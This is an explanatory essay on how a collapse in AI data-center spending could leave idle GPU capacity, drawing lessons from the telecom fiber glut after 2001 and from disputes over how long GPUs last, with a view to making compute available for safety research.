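# Surplus AI data-center capacity after a spending bust, and access for safety research

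## What would a spending bust leave idle?

An AI data center is a building where companies train and run artificial intelligence models on specialized chips, with the power supply and cooling those chips need. Technology companies have been building them at a fast-growing rate since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Many economists and investors doubt that the income from AI will cover the cost. If they are right, construction could stop abruptly and leave behind a lot of computing capacity ("compute") that nobody wants at the price its owners need. The telecom industry went through something similar after 2001, when it had laid far more optical cable than its customers could use.

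No general bust of this kind has happened as of December 2026. The possibility interests AI safety researchers because most of those outside the big AI companies are short of computing power. Lawfare points out that universities can't afford to buy or rent large numbers of chips. Some people expect a bust to make machines cheap enough for these researchers. The writer Cory Doctorow, in Pluralistic's *The AI that we'll have after AI* (2025), similarly expects bankrupt companies' chips to sell for very little and be put to good use. Others expect the same cheap machines to spread powerful AI to many more people, including careless and hostile ones.

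### Clusters, training and inference

Most AI models run on GPUs, chips that manufacturers first designed to draw images but that also suit the arithmetic of AI. A cluster is a large number of GPUs on a network fast enough for them to work on one job. Without that network, a hall of 10,000 GPUs would work only as separate small computers. Customers usually rent by the GPU-hour, meaning one GPU for one hour.

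Clusters do two kinds of work, training and inference. A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and training sets them. To train a language model, the cluster works through an enormous body of text, compares the model's prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. The GPUs have to exchange results constantly, so a big training run needs one big cluster, which it occupies for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. The parameters stay fixed, each request needs only a few GPUs for a short time, and a company can spread the work over many sites.

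Demand for training and demand for inference can fall at different speeds. A handful of companies decide how much to spend on training and could cut it within months. Inference depends on millions of customers. A commenter on the essay *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* observed that the build-out for inference costs much more and needs years of use to pay for itself. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expected about 10% of the infrastructure to go to building AI over time and 80 to 90% to delivering it to customers, according to remarks a reader quoted under IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure*. On those proportions, a complete halt to training would free only about a tenth of the machines, so a really large surplus would also require inference demand to fall short of expectations.

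Shane Greenstein of Harvard Business School doubts that training sites could switch to inference, according to *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer. Companies often put these sites far from users, where land and power are cheap, and he thinks many could end up stranded if the money for training ran out. A reader of the article replied with measurements showing that a signal takes about 51 milliseconds to go from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT took around 530 milliseconds to begin an answer. The reader looks right for most uses of chatbots, and distance alone would not strand a site, though the site would still need customers.

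### Who builds, owns, rents and lends

The biggest owners are the hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They use part of their capacity for their own AI products and rent out part. Meta builds on the same scale, mainly for its own use. Some of these companies put up their own buildings, and others pay developers to do it.

Neoclouds are newer firms whose main business is renting out GPUs. CoreWeave, the best known, began in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner. By 2025 it had 33 data centers and more than 250,000 GPUs, according to Activant Capital's *Neoclouds and the New Economics of AI Compute* (2026). Its customers included Microsoft, which had run short of its own GPUs in 2023. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, are among the largest tenants. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to pay Oracle an average of about $60 billion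 a year for computing in the years ahead.

Bond buyers, banks and private credit funds lend to all of them. In October 2025 Meta sold $30 billion of bonds and raised another $30 billion through a joint venture that kept the debt off its balance sheet, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*. Neoclouds have much less to fall back on. At the end of June 2026 CoreWeave had $35.1 billion of debt and $16.3 billion of lease liabilities, against quarterly revenue of $2.6 billion and a quarterly loss of $626 million, according to EconoTimes' *Gartner Sees at Least $4.9 Trillion Gap in AI Revenue* (2026). So a lender can have a claim on a GPU that a neocloud owns, a hyperscaler rents and a lab uses, and all four have an interest in what happens to it if it falls idle.

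In autumn 2025, IEEE ComSoc put big technology companies' spending plans at $364 billion to $400 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts 2026 capital spending at five companies at up to $828 billion: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet (Google's parent), about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Even without SpaceX, the 2026 total is about twice the 2025 figure.

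For comparison, the largest academic computing commitment in US history is a $457 million facility at the University of Texas at Austin, which the National Science Foundation is funding over ten years. *Building the AI-Forward Research University* (Kothari, Wu and colleagues, 2026) equates that to a few weeks of one hyperscaler's spending. At Amazon's planned rate for 2026, it equals about 18 hours of spending.

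*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported at the end of October that, by a Bloomberg count, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had more than $3 trillion in future commitments, made up of $1.3 trillion in leases that had not yet begun and $1.9 trillion in other orders. Alphabet's share was over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its level a year earlier. The total is rough because each company reports its commitments differently and some of the money has nothing to do with data centers. But unless the companies can get out of these contracts, a lot of capacity will open regardless of demand at the time.

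Some of the leases run for 30 years, but analysts estimate that most AI chips have a useful life of three to five years. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) attributes the danger to this mismatch, because an owner who borrows for the long term is counting on machines that age quickly to stay in use.

### What counts as a bust

A spending bust here means a sharp, lasting fall in capital spending on AI data centers, after which some capacity has no users willing to pay the old price. Surplus compute is capacity that its owner or tenant can neither use nor rent out at a price that covers its cost. The press also calls several other kinds of bad news a bust.

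Share prices can fall without any change in what companies build. On October 30, 2026, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly over AI spending and partly over a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel, but no data center emptied as a result. A long market slump could still cause a spending bust, because most of the big spenders now need investors and lenders more than they used to. Four of the five had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, which means that their investments cost more than their operations brought in.

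Spending could also continue after progress in AI models stalled, if customers kept finding new uses for existing models. Or it could collapse while models were still improving. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that researchers might find ways to build AI with far less hardware, which would help AI development but badly hurt anyone who had just borrowed to buy GPUs.

Prices can also fall without a glut. AI companies bill by the token, a fragment of a word. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that paid token use rose by 79% between October and November 2026, while the average price fell by 39%. Customers' total spending still rose by 8%, and GPU rents rose too, so the market was growing as its product got cheaper. But spending had grown by 40% in October, and the slowdown is less encouraging for data-center builders. Data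 centers depend on what customers pay, however many tokens they use, so a few more months at the slower rate would be worth noticing.

Write-downs are the hardest case to distinguish from a bust. The research firm Gartner (2026) warned in October that, if companies keep spending at their present pace, before 2031 owners may have to lower the recorded value of AI buildings and equipment that cost them over $3.5 trillion. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) explains that data-center owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue by then to cover their costs and earn a 12% return, and that Gartner expects at most $3.6 trillion. Even if that forecast is exactly right, the machines could still be running day and night for customers who pay less than the owners had hoped. Gartner is forecasting poor returns, and capacity would sit idle only if owners also couldn't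 fill their machines at the going rent.

Forecasts like this are not new. In 2025 the consultancy Bain estimated that the industry would need $2 trillion of annual revenue by 2030 and would fall $800 billion short. Transformer reported that by that autumn people were asking when a crash would come rather than whether it would. Spending plans have since doubled. The arithmetic may still turn out to be correct, but it has been a poor way to predict when a crash would happen.

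### How growing demand can still leave machines idle

A bust can happen even while demand is growing. Capacity takes years to build, so owners order it based on forecasts, and some of it can sit idle if demand grows more slowly than they forecast.

*Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers* (2026) puts the time a company needs to develop new hyperscale capacity at one to two years, and a typical data center at two to three years. Suppose an operator has a lead time of two years, and its customers use 100,000 GPUs, a number that has been doubling every year. The operator already has enough on order to reach 200,000 GPUs next year, and it now orders another 200,000 to reach 400,000 the year after. Then growth slows from 100% a year to 50%. The operator notices within a year, assumes the new rate will last, and from then on orders only what it expects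 to need.

| Year | GPUs in use (thousands) | GPUs installed (thousands) | Idle (thousands) | New orders (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| 1 | 150 | 200 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 225 | 400 | 175 | 106 |
| 3 | 338 | 400 | 62 | 253 |

Demand more than triples over these three years, but 44% of the operator's GPUs are idle in year 2. Spending stops a year before the surplus peaks. Orders fall from 200,000 to zero in a single year because the GPUs already on the way will cover likely demand until after year 3.

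How long the slump lasts depends heavily on the new growth rate. If demand grows 50% a year, the slump ends quickly, and by year 3 the operator is ordering more GPUs than ever. If it grows 20% a year, 64% of the GPUs would be idle in year 2, and customers would not use all 400,000 until year 8, when most of the original chips would be past their useful life. Both cases start with the same forecasting error, and demand rises every year in both, but only the slower one clearly fits the definition of a bust as a lasting fall in spending.

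The example omits chip wear, rival operators and, most importantly, prices. A real owner with 175,000 idle GPUs would cut the rent to attract customers who could not afford it before, so part of the surplus would be rented at lower prices and only part would stay idle.

Owners would be under strong pressure to find those customers. *Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads* (2026) puts capital recovery, meaning repaying the cost of the equipment and its financing, at 87% of the cost of inference over four years of ownership. The owner owes that money whether or not anyone uses the machines, and can't store an unsold GPU-hour to sell later. If the 87% share holds for a fully used cluster, then in year 2 of the example, with 56% of the GPUs in use, each GPU-hour sold costs the owner about two thirds more than it would at full use.

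Lead times can be far longer than two years because the electricity grid is full in many places. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) reports waits of five to seven years for a connection in Northern Virginia and more than a decade in the United Kingdom, with over 20% of the world's planned capacity at risk of delay. These queues make a glut less likely in the short run, since they hold back new supply and keep existing machines busy. But they also force owners to forecast further ahead, so a small error in the growth rate compounds into a large one.

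Chips can also sit idle because their data centers are unfinished. Musk, whose company is one of the five big spenders, wrote on October 24 that he expected "a lot of stranded compute in partially complete data centers", EconoTimes reported. He named no projects and gave no figures. GPUs that arrive before their building has power can't be used, however low the rent, until someone connects them or moves them.

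## What happened to surplus fiber after 2001, and who used it?

Telecom companies in the late 1990s also built capacity based on a growth forecast, and theirs was much further off than the one in the example above. They believed internet traffic was doubling every three or four months, or growing roughly tenfold a year, when it was actually doubling about once a year.

### The forecast

In early 2001, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko's paper *Internet growth* explained the error. He and Kerry Coffman, a colleague at AT&T's research laboratory, had collected what traffic statistics they could find. Traffic on US backbones, the internet's long-distance trunk lines, had roughly doubled each year since early 1997. Odlyzko used "doubling" to mean growth of anywhere from 70% to 150% a year, because most carriers kept their figures private. Traffic had grown at the faster rate only for a short time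 in 1995 and 1996.

Anyone could have checked the popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. At the end of 1994 the US backbone carried about 15 terabytes a month. At that rate, traffic would have grown by a factor of almost 17 million by the end of 2000, enough to send 1.5 million bits per second, day and night, to each of 500 million users. Most users had modems with a top speed of 28,000 bits per second and were typically online for less than an hour a day.

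The Telecommunications Industry Association later traced the claim to a 1997 press release from the carrier WorldCom and a 1998 US Department of Commerce report, according to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*. The department's data ended in 1996, so people were quoting the rate of a short growth spurt as current years after the spurt had ended. In late 2000 James Crowe, head of the network builder Level 3, was still telling financial analysts that fiber supply could not possibly keep up with demand.

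Odlyzko (2002) describes a second mistake in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*. Carriers applied the internet's supposed growth rate to their whole network. At the end of 1997, the internet used only 10% of US long-distance bandwidth. Voice calls used 45% and were growing by 10% a year, and private data lines used the other 45% and were growing by 40% a year. At those rates, even with internet demand doubling every year, total demand would only have quadrupled between 1997 and 2001, which matches Odlyzko's estimate of actual growth.

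### The overbuilding and the crash

Over the same four years, carriers increased US long-distance fiber miles fivefold. Engineers also found ways to send about 100 times as much data down each fiber, mainly through dense wavelength-division multiplexing, which carries many channels on one fiber by giving each its own color of light. Together, these changes raised potential capacity about 500-fold, while demand rose fourfold. In late 2002, a single fiber with 80 channels could have carried all US internet backbone traffic using less than half its capacity, if all the traffic had been going to the same place.

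The better equipment would have met the demand of 2001 without the new cable. The fiber in place in 1997 could have carried 25 times that demand, if it was full and could all take the better equipment.

Carriers spent over $100 billion on fiber across the United States, according to IEEE ComSoc, and Level 3 alone was spending about $110 million a week. About a dozen companies built 41 cross-country networks, mostly with money raised in the capital markets, especially through junk bonds, according to siliconindia's *And God Said*.

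A company could forecast demand correctly and still fail if its competitors overestimated it. Global Crossing, which laid a transatlantic cable, assumed that traffic would double each year. Odlyzko learned this as a consultant in the lawsuits after the crash and described it in a message to NANOG, a mailing list for network operators. The company also assumed that rivals would struggle to get undersea fiber, cable-laying ships and permits. Rivals got all three, and because many of them expected tenfold growth, they built far more than the market could use.

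*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the start of the bust to 2000. Between 2001 and 2004, 165 telecom companies with $749 billion of assets filed for bankruptcy, according to Caslon Analytics' *telecommunications*. Spending by US carriers may have fallen by 47% in 2002 alone, back to its 1997 level. Transformer reported that even the surviving companies lost 90% or more of their peak value. Odlyzko notes in *What caused the telecom crash* that revenue from telecom services still rose every year, and that the real collapse was among equipment suppliers. Corning, the largest fiber maker, idled its plants and laid off 12,000 workers, according to Deseret News' *Is glut killing fiber-optic firms?*.

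### How much fiber was idle, and what it cost

Estimates of the idle share varied because analysts measured different things. Laser Focus World reported that the research firm TeleGeography found only 10% of fibers carrying any traffic, and only 10% of the channels on those fibers lit, which left 99% of the potential capacity unused. This was partly deliberate. Digging a trench costs far more than the fiber, so carriers lay many spare strands at once, up to 432 in a cable, and buy the expensive electronics only when they need them.

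The bank Merrill Lynch produced another famous figure, 3%. In Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* (2001), the bank's analysts said this was average traffic as a share of available capacity. It did not account for busy hours, or for the roughly 40% of capacity that carriers hold back in case a line fails. The same measure was about 15% in the late 1980s, so the fall to 3% was large, but nobody should have expected anything near 100%.

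Some analysts denied that there was a glut. The consultancy TeleChoice, working with the carriers, found that 63% of the routes it studied between large US cities were at or near capacity, according to eWeek's *Study Fiber Glut Running Out Fast*. But a route can be short of lit channels while most of its strands are dark, meaning they have no equipment. The carriers also had an interest in the result. Prices are better evidence of a glut, because sellers short of capacity would have had no reason to cut them so far.

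In 2000, a 155-megabit-per-second circuit between New York and Los Angeles cost $1.8 million a year. By early 2002 it cost less than $150,000, according to *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?* (Mark, 2002). The annual price per megabit per second fell from about $11,600 to under $970. TeleGeography put the average fall between big US and European cities at about 70% a year for three years. Light Reading gave the firm's figure as 70% over two years, but the New York to Los Angeles price fits a fall of 70% a year.

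By then many prices were at or below the carriers' costs, and TeleGeography doubted that the glut could push them any lower. Buyers still had to shop around, since one carrier might charge four times as much as another for the same circuit.

### What universities got

A university normally bought "lit" service, paying a carrier every month for a connection of a fixed speed, and the carrier ran the whole connection. With dark fiber, the university acquired the strand itself, usually through a 20-year right of use, and had to supply everything else. Campus Technology's *Lighting Up the Network* (2003) lists optical equipment and its replacements, rented space in the buildings where networks meet, and maintenance, including someone to make sure that construction crews didn't cut the cable. Universities could usually cover these running costs with what they had been paying for lit service, but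 finding the initial lump sum was harder.

Some universities had begun building fiber networks before the crash. In 1999, Indiana's legislature gave $5 million for a network between three campuses. It opened in 2001 and increased the capacity between them 20-fold without raising operating costs. After the bust, universities had many more sellers to choose from. By the end of 2003, nearly 20 states had dark-fiber projects planned or under way, and Campus Technology was urging others to hurry, warning that the unused fiber would soon be gone.

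The national effort began in May 2003, about three years into the bust, when Internet2, a consortium that runs a research network for US universities, set up FiberCo to buy fiber from Level 3 and pass it on to regional networks. Light Reading's *Level 3 Communications will provide intercity dark fiber services to Internet2* (2003) describes the contract as multi-year and worth several million dollars. FiberCo started with 2,600 route miles, and its first customer was Indiana University, according to Internet2's *Indiana University Acquires First Inter-City Segment of Dark Fiber Through FiberCo* (2004). Buying for the whole country lowered the price of both the fiber and its maintenance. Converge Digest's *Level 3 Provides Dark Fiber to Michigan* (2004) reports that Michigan's three largest public universities also went through FiberCo, signing for routes around Chicago and Detroit at a little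 over $1 million.

National LambdaRail was the most ambitious project. A group of universities and technology companies founded it as a nonprofit in the same month as FiberCo, to own and run a national network. Futhey (2005), then Duke University's chief information officer, recounts that fewer than a dozen members launched it with $5 million each, paid over five years, or about $1 million a year. In 2000, $1 million a year would have bought little more than half of one New York–Los Angeles circuit. Now it bought a share in a national network that started with four channels, each about 65 times as fast as that circuit.

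Smaller institutions joined by pooling their money. Members of a regional consortium in Virginia each paid about $100,000 a year for five years, according to Old Dominion University (2003), so ten members could cover one $5 million share.

Once the money was in place, Cisco began installing equipment between Chicago and Pittsburgh in early September 2003, with a station every 100 kilometers along fiber bought from Level 3. On November 14 it handed over seven working channels across 674 miles, Internet2 (2003) reported. The full national route took until late 2005. It eventually covered more than 15,000 miles and cost the members nearly $100 million, according to Converge Digest's *Internet2 National LambdaRail Merger*. That comes to roughly $6,500 a mile, which is very little for a long-distance network, because someone else had already paid for the digging.

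Florida's universities started with no network and no state funding. Their heads of IT heard about LambdaRail in late 2002 and got their institutions' backing in three business days, before anyone knew what a Florida network would cost. Conrad and Sarjeant (2005), in *Leveraging National LambdaRail*, say the universities went ahead with their own money because they sensed a limited "window of opportunity." By mid-2005, ten universities had 1,540 miles of fiber in service, and physicists were using it to exchange data sets of up to 100 terabits with colleagues in California.

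These organizations had very few staff. LambdaRail employed one or two people full time and borrowed the rest from its members, and the Florida network had no employees. FiberCo later began selling engineering advice and project oversight, and the universities of Arkansas and Nebraska were early customers, according to Thomasnet's *FiberCo Announces Professional Services For Research and Higher Education Community*. Apparently, some universities found it easier to get fiber than to find people who knew how to light it.

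LambdaRail's later troubles had little to do with fiber. It was competing with Internet2 for the same universities' money. The two tried to merge and failed, which EDUCAUSE Review's *Shame On Us* lamented. LambdaRail's board rejected a second attempt in November 2007, according to Converge Digest's *Internet2-National LambdaRail Merger Terminated* (2007). In 2011 the members sold control for $100 million to Patrick Soon-Shiong, a billionaire who promised an upgrade that never came. The network closed in March 2014, according to Wikipedia's *National LambdaRail*, about nine years before a 20-year right bought in 2003 would have expired. CircleID's *Investment in National Lambda Rail* criticized Internet2 for renting its lines from Level 3, but Internet2 still runs a national research network.

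Still, members could use the network for about ten years, and its users came to include NASA and more than 280 universities and laboratories. The cheap fiber went to institutions that could raise money together within two or three years and commit for much longer. A research group with a small grant could use the network only if its university had joined.

### What companies got

Commercial buyers took far more than LambdaRail's members did. According to Network Computing, an official at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) said in 2004 that US owners had sold about $30 billion of international telecom infrastructure for about $4 billion. That is about 40 times what LambdaRail's members spent. Many of the buyers were established telecom companies or large conglomerates from outside the United States.

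| Network | Value in the boom | Later price | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyco's undersea network | Over $3 billion | $130 million | VSNL, part of India's Tata Group |
| Global Crossing | $10 billion | $250 million | Singapore Technologies |
| Qwest's part of KPNQwest, in Europe | $1.3 billion | About $50 million | TeliaSonera and other European carriers |

The Tyco figures come from techpartner.news' *India's Tata Group acquires Tyco Network at bargain price* (2004). The others come from Caslon Analytics, which also reports that a transatlantic cable built for $850 million sold for $18 million. These buyers paid between 2 and 4 cents on the dollar. The OECD's total is equivalent to about 13 cents, so the famous sales were cheaper than the typical sale.

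A low sale price didn't guarantee that anyone but the buyer would benefit. VSNL, formerly India's telecom monopoly, had exclusive rights to land and resell capacity from another cable, owned by FLAG Telecom. According to a subscriber to the NANOG mailing list, VSNL had lit perhaps a fraction of that capacity, although plenty of people in India wanted more. When the Indian company Reliance agreed to buy FLAG for $207 million in October 2003, the subscriber hoped the cable would finally open to everyone, but had doubts about Reliance too.

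Large internet companies were also interested in the surplus fiber. Google advertised in early 2005 for someone to negotiate dark-fiber contracts, though it said little publicly about what it bought.

### Did the glut make YouTube possible?

The glut probably helped YouTube, which opened in 2005, mostly by making long-distance capacity cheap. In 2002 Odlyzko put the price of a backbone connection at about $150 a month for each megabit per second, and assumed that customers used 30% of what they bought. On those figures, sending one viewer a three-minute clip at 300,000 bits per second would cost about one cent. If the price had still been 12 times higher, as it was for the New York–Los Angeles circuit in 2000, the clip would have cost about 12 cents. A free website might hope to earn one cent per view from advertising, but it would be unlikely to earn 12 cents.

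YouTube may not have needed the surplus cable. With the new equipment, the fiber in place in 1997 could carry 25 times the demand of 2001, and demand that doubled every year would not have filled it until about 2006. Better equipment would have lowered costs even if nobody had overbuilt. But overbuilding added many nearly bankrupt sellers, and without them prices would probably have fallen more slowly.

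A lot of the fiber sat unused for over a decade before streaming used up much of the oversupply in the early 2010s, according to IEEE ComSoc. Odlyzko wrote to NANOG that his impression was that carriers never lit much of the fiber from around 2000 because better fiber came on the market. In at least some cases, they pulled the new fiber through empty conduits left from the boom, when carriers had often buried four conduits and filled only one. He asked other subscribers for hard data, and without it nobody can say how much of today's video travels through fiber from the boom and how much through newer fiber in the old conduits.

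Long-distance capacity was also a small part of what a viewer needed. By Odlyzko's estimate, backbone traffic accounted for about $2 billion of the $15 billion a year that US businesses and institutions were spending on internet connections in 2002, and it cost about $3 a month for a home with broadband. In *Internet growth myths* (2001), he had already argued that the "last mile" to the customer would be the limit once long-distance fiber was plentiful. Even with free backbone capacity, a household with a 28,000-bit-per-second modem would have taken about half an hour to download that three-minute clip.

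## How do idle GPU clusters differ from unused fiber?

When universities set up FiberCo, about three years into the telecom bust, the fiber they bought was as good as when the carriers laid it. Idle GPUs would lose their usefulness much faster, because newer chips make them less attractive to run each year. They also cost more to store than unused fiber. Some other parts of a data center, however, last for decades.

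### Which parts of a data center last

A typical AI data center costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, by the research group Epoch AI. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of this, and the building, land, cooling and electrical equipment account for the other $14 billion.

| Part | Likely life | Use after a bust |
|---|---|---|
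| GPUs, servers and the network between them | Five or six years in most owners' accounts, two or three according to critics | Computing, for as long as it pays to run them |
| Cooling and backup power | Up to about 12 years | Newer chips, if the equipment can cope with them |
| Building | Decades | Newer chips or ordinary computing |
| Grid connection and substation | Decades | Whatever occupies the site next |
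| Power plants and long-distance lines | Decades | Other electricity customers |

The 12-year figure comes from CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*. The company spreads the cost of data-center equipment over up to 12 years, or the remaining lease if that is shorter, and the cost of computing equipment over six years.

A data center's building and grid connection most resemble fiber ducts. Once a duct is in the ground, replacing the fiber inside it is fairly cheap, as Transformer points out. Similarly, a new owner could replace old GPUs with better ones without waiting years for a new grid connection. The closest counterpart to dark fiber is therefore an empty hall with power, because neither can be used until someone installs equipment.

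On Epoch's figures, only about a third of AI data-center spending goes into the long-lived parts, whereas most of the spending on a cable route does. Tully (2026), in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race*, cites a Bloomberg estimate of $650 billion for this year's AI capital spending. A third of that is still over $200 billion, or about twice what carriers spent on fiber across the United States during the whole boom, ignoring inflation.

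Old data halls may not suit new chips, which may need new buildings, power and cooling, Rajgopal (2026) warns in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*. The bank Bernstein expects liquid cooling to spread as chips draw more power in less space, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Cooling is about 4% of the total cost, so a refit should be much cheaper than a new site.

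Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that much of the local energy infrastructure around data centers would probably be unnecessary if many of them closed. New power plants could serve other customers if there were any, and he thinks long-distance transmission lines would be useful in most futures. The plants and lines might help electricity users, but they wouldn't give anyone more computing.

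### What it costs to keep a GPU

An unused fiber strand uses no power and shares the cable's maintenance cost with all the other strands. In *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, Zeoli (2026) estimates that an A100, a GPU from 2020, costs about $0.40 an hour to keep running. About $0.36 of this is for colocation (rented space in a data center) and $0.05 is for electricity. Switching the GPU off saves the electricity, but the space still costs over $3,000 a year. An owner who rents that space therefore has good reason either to accept almost any price from a user or to remove the machine.

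The annual cost of a whole site depends much more on how long the chips last than on electricity. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs about $8.5 billion a year in total, including the purchase of the equipment. Its assumptions about power use and prices imply an annual electricity bill of roughly $0.6 billion. The total would rise to $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasted only three years, and fall to $7 billion if the equipment lasted seven.

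### The dispute over how long GPUs last

Companies spread the price of a machine over its expected life, which is called depreciation. Assuming a longer life lowers the expense each year and so raises reported profits. Most big owners assume five or six years. In January 2025 Amazon cut the figure for some of its servers and network equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. That month Meta (2025) raised its figure to 5.5 years, which it expected to reduce that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion.

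Michael Burry, an investor who bet against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, thinks the equipment's true useful life is two or three years. In Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*, he calls overlong depreciation schedules "one of the more common frauds of the modern era." Rajgopal reports Burry's estimate that the largest companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Bitcoin mining is a precedent. Miners depreciated their machines over five years, but more efficient models made the older ones uneconomic after about 16 months, according to DSHR's Blog (2025).

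The evidence suggests that GPUs wear out more slowly than some critics claim. A widely quoted failure rate of 9% a year comes from Meta's count of interruptions during a training run, many of which a restart could fix. Zeoli uses data from a university cluster of about 1,000 GPUs, where staff replaced six cards. The annual replacement rate was 0.36% for A100s and 0.82% for the newer H100s, although the H100 rate is based on only two replacements. Google's cloud kept its P100 chips in service until nine years after their launch.

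Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates makes a better argument, based on what GPUs earn. He calculates that an H100 earned $36,000 in its second year and lost over $4,400 in its fourth. According to Research Affiliates' *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (2026), H100 rents fell below $1 an hour in early 2026. But SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), which surveyed over 100 buyers and sellers, found that one-year contracts had risen from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March. For a GPU in use 70% of the time, the gap between $1 and $2.35 is worth about $8,300 a year, enough to turn the fourth-year loss Brightman calculates into a profit.

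Even Brightman agrees that owners would keep the chip running in year four, because it still brings in more than it costs to operate. His three-year figure is how long a GPU can earn a return for the company that bought it new. Someone who buys it cheaply from a bankrupt owner doesn't have to earn back the original price, so the running cost matters more for surplus compute.

By that standard, A100s have lasted well. Amazon rented them out for $4.10 an hour in 2020. In September 2026 they rented for $1.02 to $1.58, at least roughly three times their running cost, and in October rents were higher than in January. In August, CoreWeave signed a contract that will keep some of them in use until 2029. Burry's figure of two or three years looks wrong as an estimate of how long a GPU stays useful.

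He may still be right to worry about profits. Zeoli calculates that an H100 bought for $40,000 in 2023, including its share of the server, network and storage, would bring in about $101,000 over six years after running costs. Half of that came in the first two years, when rents were high. At the October 2025 rent of $1.70 an hour, the same purchase would take about five years to pay for itself.

### Why a shortage makes old chips look durable

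Most of the 2026 evidence comes from a market where new chips were very hard to get. SemiAnalysis reported in the spring that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before late summer. AI labs were renewing contracts for H100s instead of giving them up, and some customers were paying Amazon $14 an hour for a B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. A company that can't find a B200 will pay well for an older chip. SemiAnalysis notes that higher rents extend how long the older chip is worth running, and lower rents would shorten that time.

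In a glut, customers could choose between old and new chips, so the most anyone should pay for an old chip is the rent of a new one divided by how much more work the new one does. SemiAnalysis' *AI Value Capture* reports that Blackwell chips now produce 30 times as many tokens per second on demanding work as the H100's generation did a year earlier. At that ratio, even if a Blackwell rented for $14 an hour, an H100 could rent for at most about 47 cents. If the Blackwell rented for $7, the H100's maximum rent would be less than its running cost. The ratio somewhat overstates the difference between the chips, because software also improved during the year. SemiAnalysis also found that H100s can still be the best value for training, so some customers would pay more for them.

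Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains how resale prices could fall. Nvidia's defense of long chip lives relies on a cascade, in which the leading labs pass their old chips to companies that run finished models, which later pass them on to buyers with simpler needs. Each group has to absorb its share before the next generation of chips arrives. If too many chips arrive at once, prices drop until people who could not have afforded a new chip can buy a used one. In another resale market, used Teslas lost 25 to 30% of their value a year after the company cut the price of new ones.

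Princeton CITP also argues that owners short of power will scrap old chips to make room for efficient ones. That is true during a shortage, but a bust would leave some buildings half empty, and old GPUs there would no longer use electricity that better ones needed. Owners could then keep an old GPU running as long as a customer was willing to cover its costs.

Late 2025 may be a better guide to a glut than 2026. According to SemiAnalysis, operators had much more spare capacity before 2026 and competed on price, yet A100s still rented for $1.35 in December 2025. Princeton CITP took this price as a sign that rents had collapsed to little more than running costs, which is hard to reconcile with Zeoli's figure of 40 cents. Even late 2025 is an imperfect guide, because demand was already recovering by December and a competitive market is far from a glut.

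Most of the chips for sale just after a sudden bust would also be much younger than today's A100s. Zeoli calculates that when the number of installed GPUs grows by 50% a year, 61% of them are no more than two years old.

### Railways, steel plants and other uses

People who expect something good to come out of a bust often mention railways. Britain's railway mania of the 1840s was the largest technology bubble in history relative to the economy, Odlyzko told Transformer. Investors did terribly, but the trains earned enough to cover their running expenses, so hardly any of the lines went unused and Britain ended up with the best network in the world. GPUs could also cover their running expenses for a few years, but the railways did so for generations, and the strip of land between two cities stayed valuable even where the track wore out.

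Carlotta Perez, who studies technological revolutions at University College London, rejects the comparison for a different reason. She sees infrastructure as something that gives businesses access to more customers, as canals and railways did. AI companies already reach their customers through the internet. She considers data centers to be production capacity, "the equivalent of very expensive steel plants or hydroelectric plants."

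This seems right, and is a good reason to doubt that a glut of GPUs would set off a general boom like the one after the railway mania. It matters less to researchers who are short of computing power, because production capacity is what they need. The comparison with steel also overstates how long chips last, since Brightman puts the life of a steel mill at 40 to 45 years.

Fiber could carry phone calls, web pages or company data equally well, but Shane Greenstein argues that AI data centers are too specialized to be reused so easily. "A GPU-based data center is not good for much else," he told Transformer, not even storage and backup. Chicago's old Donnelly plant, which once printed telephone directories, now houses a data center, but he finds it much harder to imagine another use for a data center in the middle of Louisiana. CoreWeave does sell GPU time for visual effects and other non-AI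 work, and another expert suggested cryptocurrency mining at cents on the dollar. None of these markets looks big enough to replace the demand from AI.

Greenstein is less convincing on distance, because the extra delay from using a distant cluster hardly matters except for uses such as voice and live translation. In this respect GPUs are more flexible than fiber. A university in Florida could easily run an experiment on a cluster in Louisiana, but it has no use for a strand of fiber between Chicago and Pittsburgh.

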